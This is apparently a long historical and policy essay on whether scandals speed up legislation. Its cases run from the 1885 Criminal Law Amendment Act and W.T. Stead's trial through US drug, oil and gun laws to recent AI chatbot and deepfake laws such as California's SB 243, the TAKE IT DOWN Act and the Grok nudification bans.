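Writers disagree about what Labouchere was trying to do. The journalist Frank Harris, a friend of Oscar Wilde, wrote that Labouchere wanted to make the whole bill look ridiculous. Historians who agree with Harris cite Labouchere's habit of obstructing legislation. Others think he was serious, and cite his later demands for a fuller investigation of a male brothel in Cleveland Street. Stead had also written to him about homosexuality in London and other large cities, and the first "Maiden Tribute" article had listed "unnatural crimes" among the things the law should punish.

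The debate fits a sincere motive a little better. Labouchere had tried a version of his custody clause in committee and argued hard for it the same evening, which would be odd if he hoped to defeat the bill. But Harris's theory requires only that the indecency clause should look absurd, and the debate does not rule that out. Labouchere's explanation of that clause does not match its wording. He said that the existing law on this kind of assault covered only victims under 13 and that he wanted to extend it to people of any age. But the clause did not mention assault, so it also applied to two men who had both consented. Careless drafting may explain some of its reach, whatever he intended.

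Sodomy was already a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but prosecutors had to prove penetration and often could not. The new offence required no such proof, and because the Act did not define gross indecency, a jury could apply the term to almost any sexual contact between men. The writer John Addington Symonds objected that the clause would help blackmailers, and lawyers came to call it the "blackmailer's charter". MPs had spent hours on the danger that girls would blackmail men, but none mentioned blackmail in connection with this clause.

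In 1895 a court convicted Wilde under the clause and gave him the maximum sentence, two years with hard labour. The mathematician Alan Turing, convicted under it in 1952, accepted hormone injections instead of prison. Parliament re-enacted the offence in 1956. In 1967 it legalised private sexual acts between consenting men aged 21 and over in England and Wales, and it extended this to Scotland in 1980 and Northern Ireland in 1982.

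### Who enforced the Act

Critics had asked since 9 July why the police did not use the laws they already had. On 6 August an Irish MP, Philip Callan, proposed making it an offence for a senior police officer or official to ignore a subordinate's report of a brothel. He alleged that an inspector named Minahan had lost his post for reporting brothels run by Mary Jeffries, whose guilty plea in May had disappointed the campaigners. As Home Secretary, Harcourt had investigated Minahan's charges and found them baseless. The Speaker ordered Callan to sit down for "irrelevance and tedious repetition", and his clause got no further.

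The government made it easier for private citizens to start a prosecution. Under an eighteenth-century law, local inhabitants could report a disorderly house to a constable, who had to bring the case, largely at public expense. Cross extended this procedure to the quicker trials before magistrates that the new Act allowed. According to Hansard, one member objected that nobody would be responsible for the honesty of such a prosecution.

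These rules suited the National Vigilance Association, which Stead and other campaigners founded in August 1885 to get the Act enforced. As a private society with no official powers, it collected evidence, pressed the police and magistrates to act, and brought cases itself. Brothels were easier to prosecute than procurers because a neighbour could watch a house, while a procuring case depended on a frightened witness and, under the new Act, on further evidence to support her.

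Hopwood had predicted in the Commons that if the authorities closed the houses, the women would be "driven from pillar to post" and people would extort money from them wherever they went. He said that Edinburgh and Glasgow had already tried this and that the women found their way back. A century later, Judith Walkowitz also criticised the Act, arguing that it gave the police far greater power over poor women, which Josephine Butler and her allies had always opposed. Dropping clause 9 had therefore protected women in the street more than indoors.

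### The trial of Stead

Staveley Hill wanted to use the bill against the newspaper as well. On 6 August he proposed up to two years in prison and a £200 fine for publishing anything "calculated or tending to debauch", and predicted that Stead's stories would prove false. Webster replied that prosecuting the paper would only have spread the material further, and asked whether the clause would also ban French novels. Sir Robert Fowler, the Lord Mayor of London, disliked the articles but had no doubt that they had got the bill passed.

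According to Hansard's summary, Cross then said that the government had taken up the bill because of the articles. This was much plainer than anything he had said on 30 July. He also regretted the publication, and thought Stead should have taken his information to the Home Secretary instead. Staveley Hill withdrew the clause.

Within a month of royal assent, the government was prosecuting Stead on other grounds. His first article had ended with the story of "Lily", whose real name was Eliza Armstrong, a girl of 13 whose mother had supposedly sold her for £5. Stead had not told his readers that he was the buyer. Rebecca Jarrett, a former brothel-keeper working for him, had arranged the purchase in June, and the Salvation Army had then placed the girl with a family in France. The list of press reports in Attacking the Devil's *W.T. Stead & the Eliza Armstrong Case* shows that *Lloyd's Weekly*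 was covering the case by 9 August, five days before assent. The Spectator reported the prosecution on 5 September and expected Stead to show that he had broken the law out of a sincere desire to strengthen it.

The prosecutors did not need the new Act to charge Jarrett. They used an 1861 law against taking an unmarried girl under 16 from her parents against their will, according to Attacking the Devil's *The Eliza Armstrong Case*. This supports the critics who had said in July that existing law already covered much of the trade. But the charge would have failed if both parents had really agreed to sell her. Labouchere's custody clause, though flawed, was aimed at such parents.

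The trial opened at the Old Bailey on 23 October, with Webster leading the prosecution. On 7 November the jury convicted Stead and Jarrett of abducting Eliza against her father's will and acquitted Bramwell Booth. The jurors could not agree on whether Jarrett had tricked the mother by pretending to want a servant, but they found that the mother had not consented to her daughter's use for immoral purposes. The Spectator reported that they also said Stead had acted from the highest motives and urged the government to administer the new Act efficiently.

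A short second trial, for indecent assault, followed three days later. The jury convicted a midwife, Madame Mourey, of the assault, and Stead, Jarrett and an assistant named Jacques of aiding her. Mourey received six months with hard labour, Jarrett six months without it, Stead three months and Jacques one, according to The Spectator. In *Mr. Justice Henry Charles Lopes’ Sentence*, the judge credited Stead with good motives but told him he had acted recklessly and against the advice of everyone he consulted. According to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand, the judge also thought that Jarrett had deceived Stead and that Stead had published "a distorted account" of the case.

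### Were the articles accurate?

The verdict discredited the best-known story in the series, at least on the mother's consent, the point that had shocked readers most. The Pall Mall Gazette's *The Press on the Armstrong Case* (1885) reprinted a comment from *The Times* that Stead had published on insufficient evidence. The committee that included Cardinal Manning had vouched for the articles as a whole, and one of its members, Samuel Morley, had told the Commons that things were worse than Stead described. One false story does not refute the rest, and the Lords had heard evidence of the trade from other witnesses years earlier. But if the facts about Eliza had come out in the first week of July, ministers would have had a respectable reason to leave the bill alone. By the time a jury heard them, the Act had been in force for more than two months.

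A more serious criticism is that punishing procurers and raising the age of consent may have left the main cause of the trade untouched. Gorham (1978), in *The "maiden tribute of modern Babylon" re-examined*, argued that Stead and his allies saw young prostitutes as passive innocents trapped by wicked individuals, but that many of the girls had turned to prostitution because they were poor and had few other choices. Stead had partly guarded against this objection in his first article, where he conceded that most of London's prostitutes "have not come there by the road of organized rape" and said that he was writing about a minority.

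Some MPs saw the problem at the time. One told the House on 7 August that people outside Parliament expected the bill to affect rich seducers, but that it would affect thousands of poor men for every rich one. He said most of the offences against poor men's daughters happened in their own homes and neighbourhoods. Harcourt warned that no man with young sons would now employ a girl under 16 in his house. If employers did react that way, these girls would have lost access to domestic service, one of the few respectable jobs open to them. Another member answered that girls went into service much too early anyway.

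The age of consent, however, protected a girl of 14 whether a procurer had tricked her or she had gone with a man because she needed the money, so it did not depend on Stead's account of the causes. The House ensured this by refusing to exempt men whose victims were prostitutes. One opponent of the exemption said that the law should take away these children's means of living and that society should come to their rescue at the same time. The Act took away their means of living but provided no money, work or lodging, though ministers had put a separate bill on working-class housing next on that day's list.

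## How often do scandals and disasters change the law?

Congress failed for years to pass laws on food, drugs and oil spills, then passed each within a year and a half of a scandal or disaster. The table shows the number of days from each event to the president's signature. The equivalent figure for the 1885 Act is 39 days.

| Law | Earlier attempts | Event | Days to signature | Was a text ready? |
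|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Several bills since the 1890s | Publication of *The Jungle*, 26 February 1906 | 124 | Yes, and the Senate had just passed it |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Bills since June 1933 | First reports of deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, 11 October 1937 | 257 | Yes, except for the clause on new drugs |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | A bill since April 1961, after hearings that began in 1959 | News that thalidomide had nearly reached American pharmacies, 15 July 1962 | 87 | Yes, though a committee had weakened it |
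| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Bills since the mid-1970s | Grounding of the *Exxon Valdez*, 24 March 1989 | 512 | Partly |

The counts depend on the start date. Counting from November 1961, when thalidomide's German maker withdrew the drug, would give more than 300 days. *The Jungle* had already appeared in instalments in a socialist newspaper in 1905, so its count could also start earlier.

### *The Jungle* and the law of 1906

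Upton Sinclair wrote his novel about the Chicago stockyards to expose the working conditions, but readers focused on the filthy meat (Gordon 2015, *Encouraging a Broader Narrative of American Pure Food Legislation*). By then, Congress had been considering food and drug bills for well over a decade. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap 2004) attributes the earlier failures to conflict among the groups that wanted a law. Butter producers wanted rules that would hurt margarine. Makers of cream of tartar baking powder and makers of the cheaper alum kind each called the other's product dangerous. Distillers of straight and blended whiskey had a similar quarrel. Federal officials wanted wider powers, which state officials resented.

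Law and Libecap conclude that the press affected when the law passed. Sensational articles and Sinclair's book aroused the public in 1905 and 1906, which made it easier to form a majority from groups that had been blocking one another. They are more critical of the journalists than most accounts are. Government chemists had found plenty of watered milk and adulterated lard, but there was little evidence that processed food was poisoning people on a large scale, and magazines had a commercial motive to print sensational stories.

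The Senate passed the food and drug bill by 63 votes to 4 on 21 February 1906, five days before *The Jungle* came out as a book. The novel may have helped in the House of Representatives, and magazines had been publishing articles on quack medicines since the previous autumn. The dates are therefore compatible with Law and Libecap's claim about the press as a whole, but not with the popular story that one novel produced the law. Congress dealt with the stockyards mainly through a separate Meat Inspection Act, which President Theodore Roosevelt signed on the same day as the food and drug law.

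### How much did the elixir explain in 1938?

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling it as a raspberry-flavoured liquid, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test its toxicity, and the law did not require such a test. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children.

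Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), they could legally do so only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no charge to bring. The agency's head, Walter Campbell, publicly complained that it had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and called for a comprehensive new law. In Kingdon's terms, he was coupling the deaths with a bill his own staff had helped draft four years earlier.

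Medical histories usually present the Act as a direct response to the deaths. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, writes that Congress passed it "in reaction to this calamity". Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, treat such accounts as part of a wider "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event arouses the public and the outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. They note that this narrative has become common among scholars. If it were right about 1938, we would expect the bill to have been in real danger of failing before the deaths, the public to have demanded it afterwards, and its opponents to have given way.

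The best source on all three points is David Cavers, a law professor who had helped write the original bill. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939), he wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". The affected industries feared they would lose their customers' good will if they defeated the bill outright, so they mostly tried to weaken it. The Senate had passed a version on 9 March 1937, seven months before anyone reported a death from the elixir.

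A dispute over advertising had done most to stop the bill. Its supporters wanted the FDA to police advertisements for food and drugs, while many manufacturers preferred the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties. In June 1936 the House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died with that Congress. Before the elixir went on sale, the commission's allies began moving the advertising powers they wanted into a separate bill, which Congress approved in March 1938. Settling the dispute made the main bill much easier to pass, and this could explain its passage in June 1938 about as well as the deaths do.

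There is also little evidence of a public outcry over the bill. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, and a mother who had lost her daughter wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt asking him to prevent such sales. But few people seem to have connected the deaths with the bill. According to Cavers, the *New York Times* mentioned it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers had worked on the bill and resented the newspapers for ignoring it, so he may have understated the public's interest, but that would not easily explain the letters.

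The disputes holding up the bill still mattered to apple growers after the deaths, though Gordon suggests that these disputes looked increasingly trivial. The growers disliked federal limits on the lead and arsenic residues that insecticides left on fruit. In the spring of 1938 they persuaded a House committee to let any of the more than 80 federal district courts suspend a food or drug regulation. The Secretary of Agriculture said it would be better to keep the old law than to pass the bill in that form. The House passed it anyway on 1 June because, as Cavers put it, "apples outweighed arguments". Negotiators from the two chambers then softened the clause.

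The elixir had a much clearer effect on the Act's contents. Cavers held it "directly responsible" for the clause on new drugs. He thought none of the earlier bills would necessarily have prevented the deaths, since they would have let the FDA act only after a dangerous drug was on sale. Within weeks of the disaster the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, introduced a short separate measure requiring officials to find a new drug safe before anyone could sell it. A fuller version went into the main bill, which had previously lacked such a requirement, and became the best-known part of the 1938 Act.

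It is unclear whether the rest of the bill would have passed that year without the elixir. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) calls it difficult to say how long the bill would have taken without public support, or whether it could have passed at all. Ballentine's claim that the deaths "hastened" it seems about right. The elixir may have influenced what the bill said more than when it passed, which is the opposite of the effect Stead's articles had in 1885.

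### Thalidomide and the *Exxon Valdez*

The 1962 law grew out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. He introduced a bill in 1961, but in June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee removed much of it. A month later the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it by October.

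The reforms that followed thalidomide did not closely match the problem it had exposed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Dying for Regulatory Reform*, which argues for looser drug regulation, points out that the FDA had never approved thalidomide and that most of the harm occurred in Europe. The existing law had therefore worked, and Ballentine credits the new-drug clause of 1938 with preventing a worse disaster in the United States. Kefauver's best-known reform required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, but thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the problem was its danger. Congress adopted the effectiveness rule largely because a bill containing it already existed when the news broke. Kefauver's proposals to lower prices by weakening drug patents, which were closer to his original purpose, did not pass.

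The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and especially about whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. The wreck made it much harder to argue for overriding state laws, and the final Act left states free to impose higher liability. Congress still took nearly 17 months to pass it. Tankers caused further spills off California in February 1990 and off Texas that June, which is probably why the policy window stayed open far longer than the one Stead used.

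### Why successful cases mislead

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six members of staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Federal law required licensed gun dealers to check buyers' backgrounds but exempted many private sellers. In polls, about nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, wrote a compromise that would have extended the checks to gun shows and online sales. On 17 April 2013 senators voted 54 to 46 for it, six votes short of the 60 it needed to pass.

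That vote came about four months after the shooting, roughly the interval between *The Jungle* and the 1906 Act. The reformers had an event at least as shocking, a written proposal, sponsors from both parties and much better evidence of public support, but they lacked the votes of senators whose supporters disagreed. The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting* noted in 2022 that major new gun legislation would probably need at least ten Republican senators, many of whom represented people opposed to gun control. None of the 30 states with Republican-controlled legislatures had banned assault weapons, although a majority of Americans supported a ban in polls.

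A month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress did pass a gun law. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes to take guns from dangerous people, but it did not require checks on every sale. Sandy Hook failed to change the law in the sense that the bill before the Senate in 2013 was not enacted, but whether it failed altogether depends partly on how long one waits and what one counts as success.

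A list of laws that followed disasters would omit the disasters after which bills failed, such as Sandy Hook. Suppose that over several decades, 100 stalled bills are followed by a shock and 100 similar bills are not, and that five in each group become law. A historian could write five persuasive accounts of how a tragedy broke the deadlock, even though the shocks made no difference. Measuring the effect of shocks requires knowing how often stalled bills pass after one and how often similar bills pass without one.

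Case studies can correct for some of this by including weak responses as well as strong ones. In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues examined what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from tighter standards and reorganised agencies to gestures that disguised inaction. But a study that starts with shocks big enough to be called crises cannot be used to estimate how often shocks in general lead to legislation.

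### Mass shootings and state gun laws

The American states provide a better test because there are 50 of them, and one may have a mass shooting in a year when its neighbours have none. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all the states between 1990 and 2014 for *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, later published in the *Journal of Public Economics*. They counted a shooting if the gunman killed at least four people in an incident unrelated to gangs or other crime, and if at least three of the dead were neither his relatives nor his partners.

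Luca and colleagues compared the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences. Their model accounted for each state's usual level of legislative activity, its own trend, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The comparison is fair if shootings do not tend to happen in states that were about to change their gun laws anyway. The researchers tested 32 possible predictors of a shooting, and only unemployment was associated with a higher risk. They also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with imaginary shootings assigned at random to states and years without real ones, and found no sign that the method produced false effects.

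A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of all gun deaths, but each of those deaths affected the number of bills about as much as 125 ordinary gun homicides. That ratio is a rough estimate because ordinary homicides are less random and their victims differ in other ways.

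The effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not statistically significant |
| Firearm laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not statistically significant |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, not statistically significant |
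| Laws tightening gun restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Shootings led to more gun laws mainly where Republicans were in charge, and many of those laws made guns easier to buy or carry. A Texas Republican quoted in the study by Luca and colleagues thought the way to deal with people with guns was to have other people with guns. Luca and colleagues suggest that parties use the attention to act on issues where their own voters trust them. Supporters of gun rights were also better organised than their opponents and more likely to write to their representatives or give money.

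The results for enacted laws are less reliable than those for bills. Two of eight hired coders read a summary of each law and judged whether it tightened or loosened restrictions, but they agreed only 52% of the time. Luca and colleagues therefore based the last two rows of the table on 37% of the laws. Their estimates for tightening were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Shootings with ten or more deaths did lead to more tightening under both parties, though only 11 cases support this. In a later case, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 in March 2018, three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. A year later it allowed more teachers to carry guns.

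The study's design prevents it from detecting a national response. If Sandy Hook led legislators in every state to introduce bills, the increase would be counted as an effect of the year 2013, not of the shooting. Luca and colleagues' figures may therefore be too low for the most famous shootings.

Most bills fail, whatever prompts them. Only about 16% of the firearm bills in the data became law, and at that rate 2.4 extra bills would produce less than half an extra law. Judging a shooting's effect on the law by the bills legislators announced afterwards would therefore badly overestimate it. Preparation may improve the odds. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of gun control to have specific policies ready in future, unlike earlier campaigners. Opponents were preparing too, and by then more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new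 gun restrictions.

### Which disasters get attention

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland used news coverage and testimony to Congress to compare hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Hurricanes did enormous damage but produced little pressure for new policy beyond relief for the victims. Earthquakes produced more, because seismologists and engineers had formed a profession with ideas about preventing damage, and came to Washington after each earthquake to explain those ideas. Oil spills strengthened environmental groups against an industry that had been keeping the subject quiet. Nuclear accidents drew in organised supporters and opponents, who argued about what the accident meant. If Birkland is right, the amount of harm is a poor predictor of the political response, and whether anyone is ready to use the event matters more.

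The news also has limited space. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether news coverage made the US government more likely to send aid. Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so a simple comparison would not show whether coverage made the difference. They therefore looked at disasters that happened to coincide with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, which don't affect how much help the victims need. The United States was less likely to send relief when the news was busy. By their estimates, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties to have the same chance of aid as one at an ordinary time.

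They also estimated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano to get the same expected coverage, and that a disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe (figures quoted in *Natural disasters and news media bias*, a 2017 economics blog post). Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got much more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold, though the number of deaths also had a strong effect.

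Foreign aid is easier to influence than legislation. As Luca and colleagues point out, officials can approve relief within days, while a bill may have to wait until the legislature next meets, when the Olympics are over and most interest in the disaster has faded. Competing news might therefore affect laws less than aid, but it could also affect them more, because a bill needs attention to last for months. Luca and colleagues found that an additional hour of national television news about guns after a shooting was associated with 13% more firearm bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so they could not separate the effect of coverage from that of the death toll.

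The publisher of an exposé can avoid some competing news by holding the story back until a crowded week has passed.

### Do exposés work through public anger?

The usual theory of investigative journalism has the same steps as the tragedy narrative. A reporter reveals a wrong, the public becomes angry, and officials act to satisfy it. David Protess and colleagues at Northwestern University called this the "mobilization model" and tested it in *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991). They persuaded journalists to tell them about six investigations before publication, so they could ask members of the public and policymakers the same questions before and after, and follow what government did.

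One of the six was a 1981 NBC television report on fraud in home health care, which made both the public and policymakers take the problem more seriously. But the reporters had been working with Senate subcommittee staff for months before the broadcast, and the senators had already planned hearings. The researchers concluded that this collaboration, not the change in public opinion, led to the official response. A newspaper series on rape in Chicago changed few minds among the public or policymakers, and its clearest effect was that the newspaper covered rape more thoroughly afterwards. A television series on police brutality in the same city fit the model better, because it shifted public attitudes before reforms followed.

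Protess and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of result. Officials may hold hearings or set up a commission, punish particular people, or change laws, regulations or budgets. Hearings are the easiest to arrange with a reporter in advance, and an official can announce one on the day the story appears, which makes the exposé look effective even if nothing else happens.

Stead's campaign fits the mobilisation model better than the NBC report does, since he worked without ministers and a public outcry came before they acted. The difference may be because Stead was trying to force ministers to find time for a bill, whereas the NBC reporters had found senators who already wanted to act.

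Six investigations, mostly in one city, are too few to show how often exposés change the law. They may also be unusual, because editors had to trust the researchers with their plans. This advance access makes the study valuable but has made it difficult to repeat on a larger scale. James Hamilton's *Democracy's Detectives* (2016) used thousands of entries for an American investigative reporting prize, in which journalists described the results of their work. The entries give a much broader view of what exposés can achieve, but newspapers seldom submit stories that went unnoticed.

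Popular exposés helped to start work on the 1938 drug law, but they were not enough to get it passed, and the bill spent five years in Congress. In 1933 one of them, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, a book about dangerous foods, drugs and cosmetics, went through 13 reprints in six months, according to Gordon. The FDA also assembled an exhibition of products it could not legally stop, including a diabetes "cure" made from a weed and an eyelash dye that could blind the user. Journalists called it the "Chamber of Horrors", and it travelled to the Chicago World's Fair and the White House.

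Cavers blamed the press for much of the delay. Magazines had campaigned for the 1906 Act, but in the 1930s the large ones were silent or hostile, mainly, he thought, because the bill threatened their advertising income. One of the chief opponents of official quality grades for food was a spokesman for magazine publishers, who feared that shoppers would stop relying on advertised brands. After Copeland dropped the grades in 1934, the publishers' opposition fell sharply.

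## Which AI laws followed an incident, and which passed without one?

By June 2026, legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union had passed several AI measures after a publicised incident, and American states had passed a few without one. The table covers the measures that followed an incident. Three of them concern Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which people used to make sexualised images of women and children. The counts for those three start on 12 January 2026, when a British minister responded in Parliament, although the images had already been circulating for some days. "Nudification" tools use AI to make people in photographs appear undressed.

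| Measure | Event | Was a text ready? | Days to final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | News of a lawsuit over a Florida boy's death, 23 October 2024 | No | 355 |
| The same law, counted from a later case | News of a California boy's death, 26 August 2025 | Yes, and one chamber had passed it | 48 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Fake nude images at a Texas school, 2 October 2023 | No, though there were laws on real images | 595 |
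| British offence of creating intimate deepfakes | Grok | Yes, Parliament had already enacted it | 25, to the day it took effect |
| British ban on nudification tools | Grok | Ministers had planned it, and a suitable bill was before Parliament | 107 |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Grok | A bill on other AI rules was before the EU's legislators | 168 |

The four shortest intervals all belong to measures that already had a text, or at least a bill that could carry them.

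### The deaths of two teenagers and SB 243

Companion chatbots simulate a friend or partner and keep up the relationship over many conversations. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of talking to one on Character.AI. His death became national news in October, when the *New York Times* reported his mother's lawsuit against the company. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)*, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, which was 99 days after the *Times* report.

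Padilla cited the Florida death as a reason for the bill in *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an official California Legislature analysis for members. The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, testified at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The analysis also describes a Belgian man who died after long conversations with a chatbot. The press had reported his case in March 2023, nearly two years before California had a bill. He was an adult, but he also lived on another continent, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the victim's age mattered.

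The effect of the second case is harder to judge. On 26 August 2025 the *New York Times* reported the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature the next day. The Assembly passed the bill on 10 September by 59 votes to 1, the Senate passed the final version a day later by 33 to 3, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that many had opposed the bill at first and that it gained a lot of support after Raine's death.

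The votes only modestly support that account. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 28 to 5, and no Assembly committee recorded more than one vote against it. Legislators had also weakened the bill on 4 September, nine days after the news about Raine. They replaced outside audits with self-reporting, exempted video games and smart speakers, and required three-hourly reminders that the chatbot is not human only for users the company knows to be minors. Padilla's *Letter to Colleague SB 243* (2025) had promised to prevent "addictive engagement patterns", but the legislature's list of the bill's major provisions a week later included no such measure.

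The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support because of these changes, according to a letter printed in the California Legislature's analysis. The trade group TechNet still opposed the bill, mainly because it thought the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad, but also because the bill let families sue. The extra votes in September may therefore reflect a milder bill as much as public feeling about Raine. His death probably made it harder to vote against the bill, but it did not stop legislators from making the bill less strict.

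Newsom did not sign another bill that child advocates supported (Lecher, 2025, *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health*). OpenAI then proposed a ballot initiative that reused the language of SB 243 and would have required a two-thirds vote in both chambers for any further chatbot protections, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Padilla, who called his law a first step, responded with a new bill to strengthen it. A weak law can close a policy window, and this initiative would also have made later protections harder to pass.

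### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that a fellow student had used AI to make nude images from ordinary photographs of her and her friends. Her mother began contacting politicians in December. Senator Ted Cruz's office replied in April 2024, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025), and Cruz later called Berry "the impetus for this bill".

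The contents of the law support what he said. It makes it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images without consent, and it gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. Berry's family had spent months trying to get Snapchat to take down the accounts that spread the images, and succeeded only after Cruz told his staff to contact the company.

Her case explains the timing less well. Cruz introduced the bill on 18 June 2024 and the Senate passed it on 3 December, according to The Lobby News' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024), but the House did not act on it before that Congress ended. Cruz reintroduced it in the new Congress. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 February 2025, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*, and the House followed on 28 April with only two votes against. The incident was the same in both Congresses, but by 2025 the president's wife,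 Melania Trump, was campaigning for the bill. The Texas Tribune reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap also endorsed it. President Trump signed it 595 days after the images appeared, longer than the 512 days between the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Oil Pollution Act.

Much of the policy work predated the incident. States had been passing laws against "revenge porn" for 12 years, and in 2022 Congress had given victims a right to sue, though it did not explicitly include altered images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets out this history and identifies an ambiguity in the new law. The Act's criminal clauses treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but its removal clause mentions only the depictions. A court could conclude that platforms need not remove fakes, which would defeat much of the law's purpose, although the Act's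 definitions also support the opposite reading.

### Grok in Britain and the European Union

Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, responded to the Grok images in her *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* on 12 January 2026. She announced that a new offence of creating intimate images without consent, or asking someone to create them, would come into force that week. Parliament had already enacted the offence in an Act that received royal assent on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill*.

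The offence took effect slightly later than Kendall had said it would. A justice minister signed the order on 15 January, but the offence did not come into force until 6 February, according to the UK Ministry of Justice's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). In *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026), the End Violence Against Women Coalition complained that the delay had harmed many women and girls. Ministers very probably acted faster because of the scandal, but it did not influence what the offence says.

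Kendall also promised to ban nudification tools through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The government had been pursuing such a ban before her statement, according to IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*. MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026) reported that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, was concerned that the ban might not cover a general chatbot like Grok, because it would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to make nudified images.

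According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the bill received royal assent on 29 April with a 48-hour removal rule like the American one. The Act also requires chatbots, including Grok, to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). That duty answers at least part of Onwurah's objection. Ministers had already planned the ban on tools, so any effect the scandal had on the Act's contents is more likely to be in the rules for chatbots.

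The EU added its nudification ban to a bill that the European Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and postpone parts of it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists the later stages. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament adopted a version with the ban, by 569 votes to 45 according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reported that the Parliament then refused to settle without the ban. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and member states gave final approval on 29 June.

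The Next Web described the ban as covering tools whose primary purpose is to undress people in images. The European Parliament's *AI Act* describes it as also covering systems that can make such images and lack adequate safeguards against doing so. By that description, a general-purpose chatbot without those safeguards could fall under the ban.

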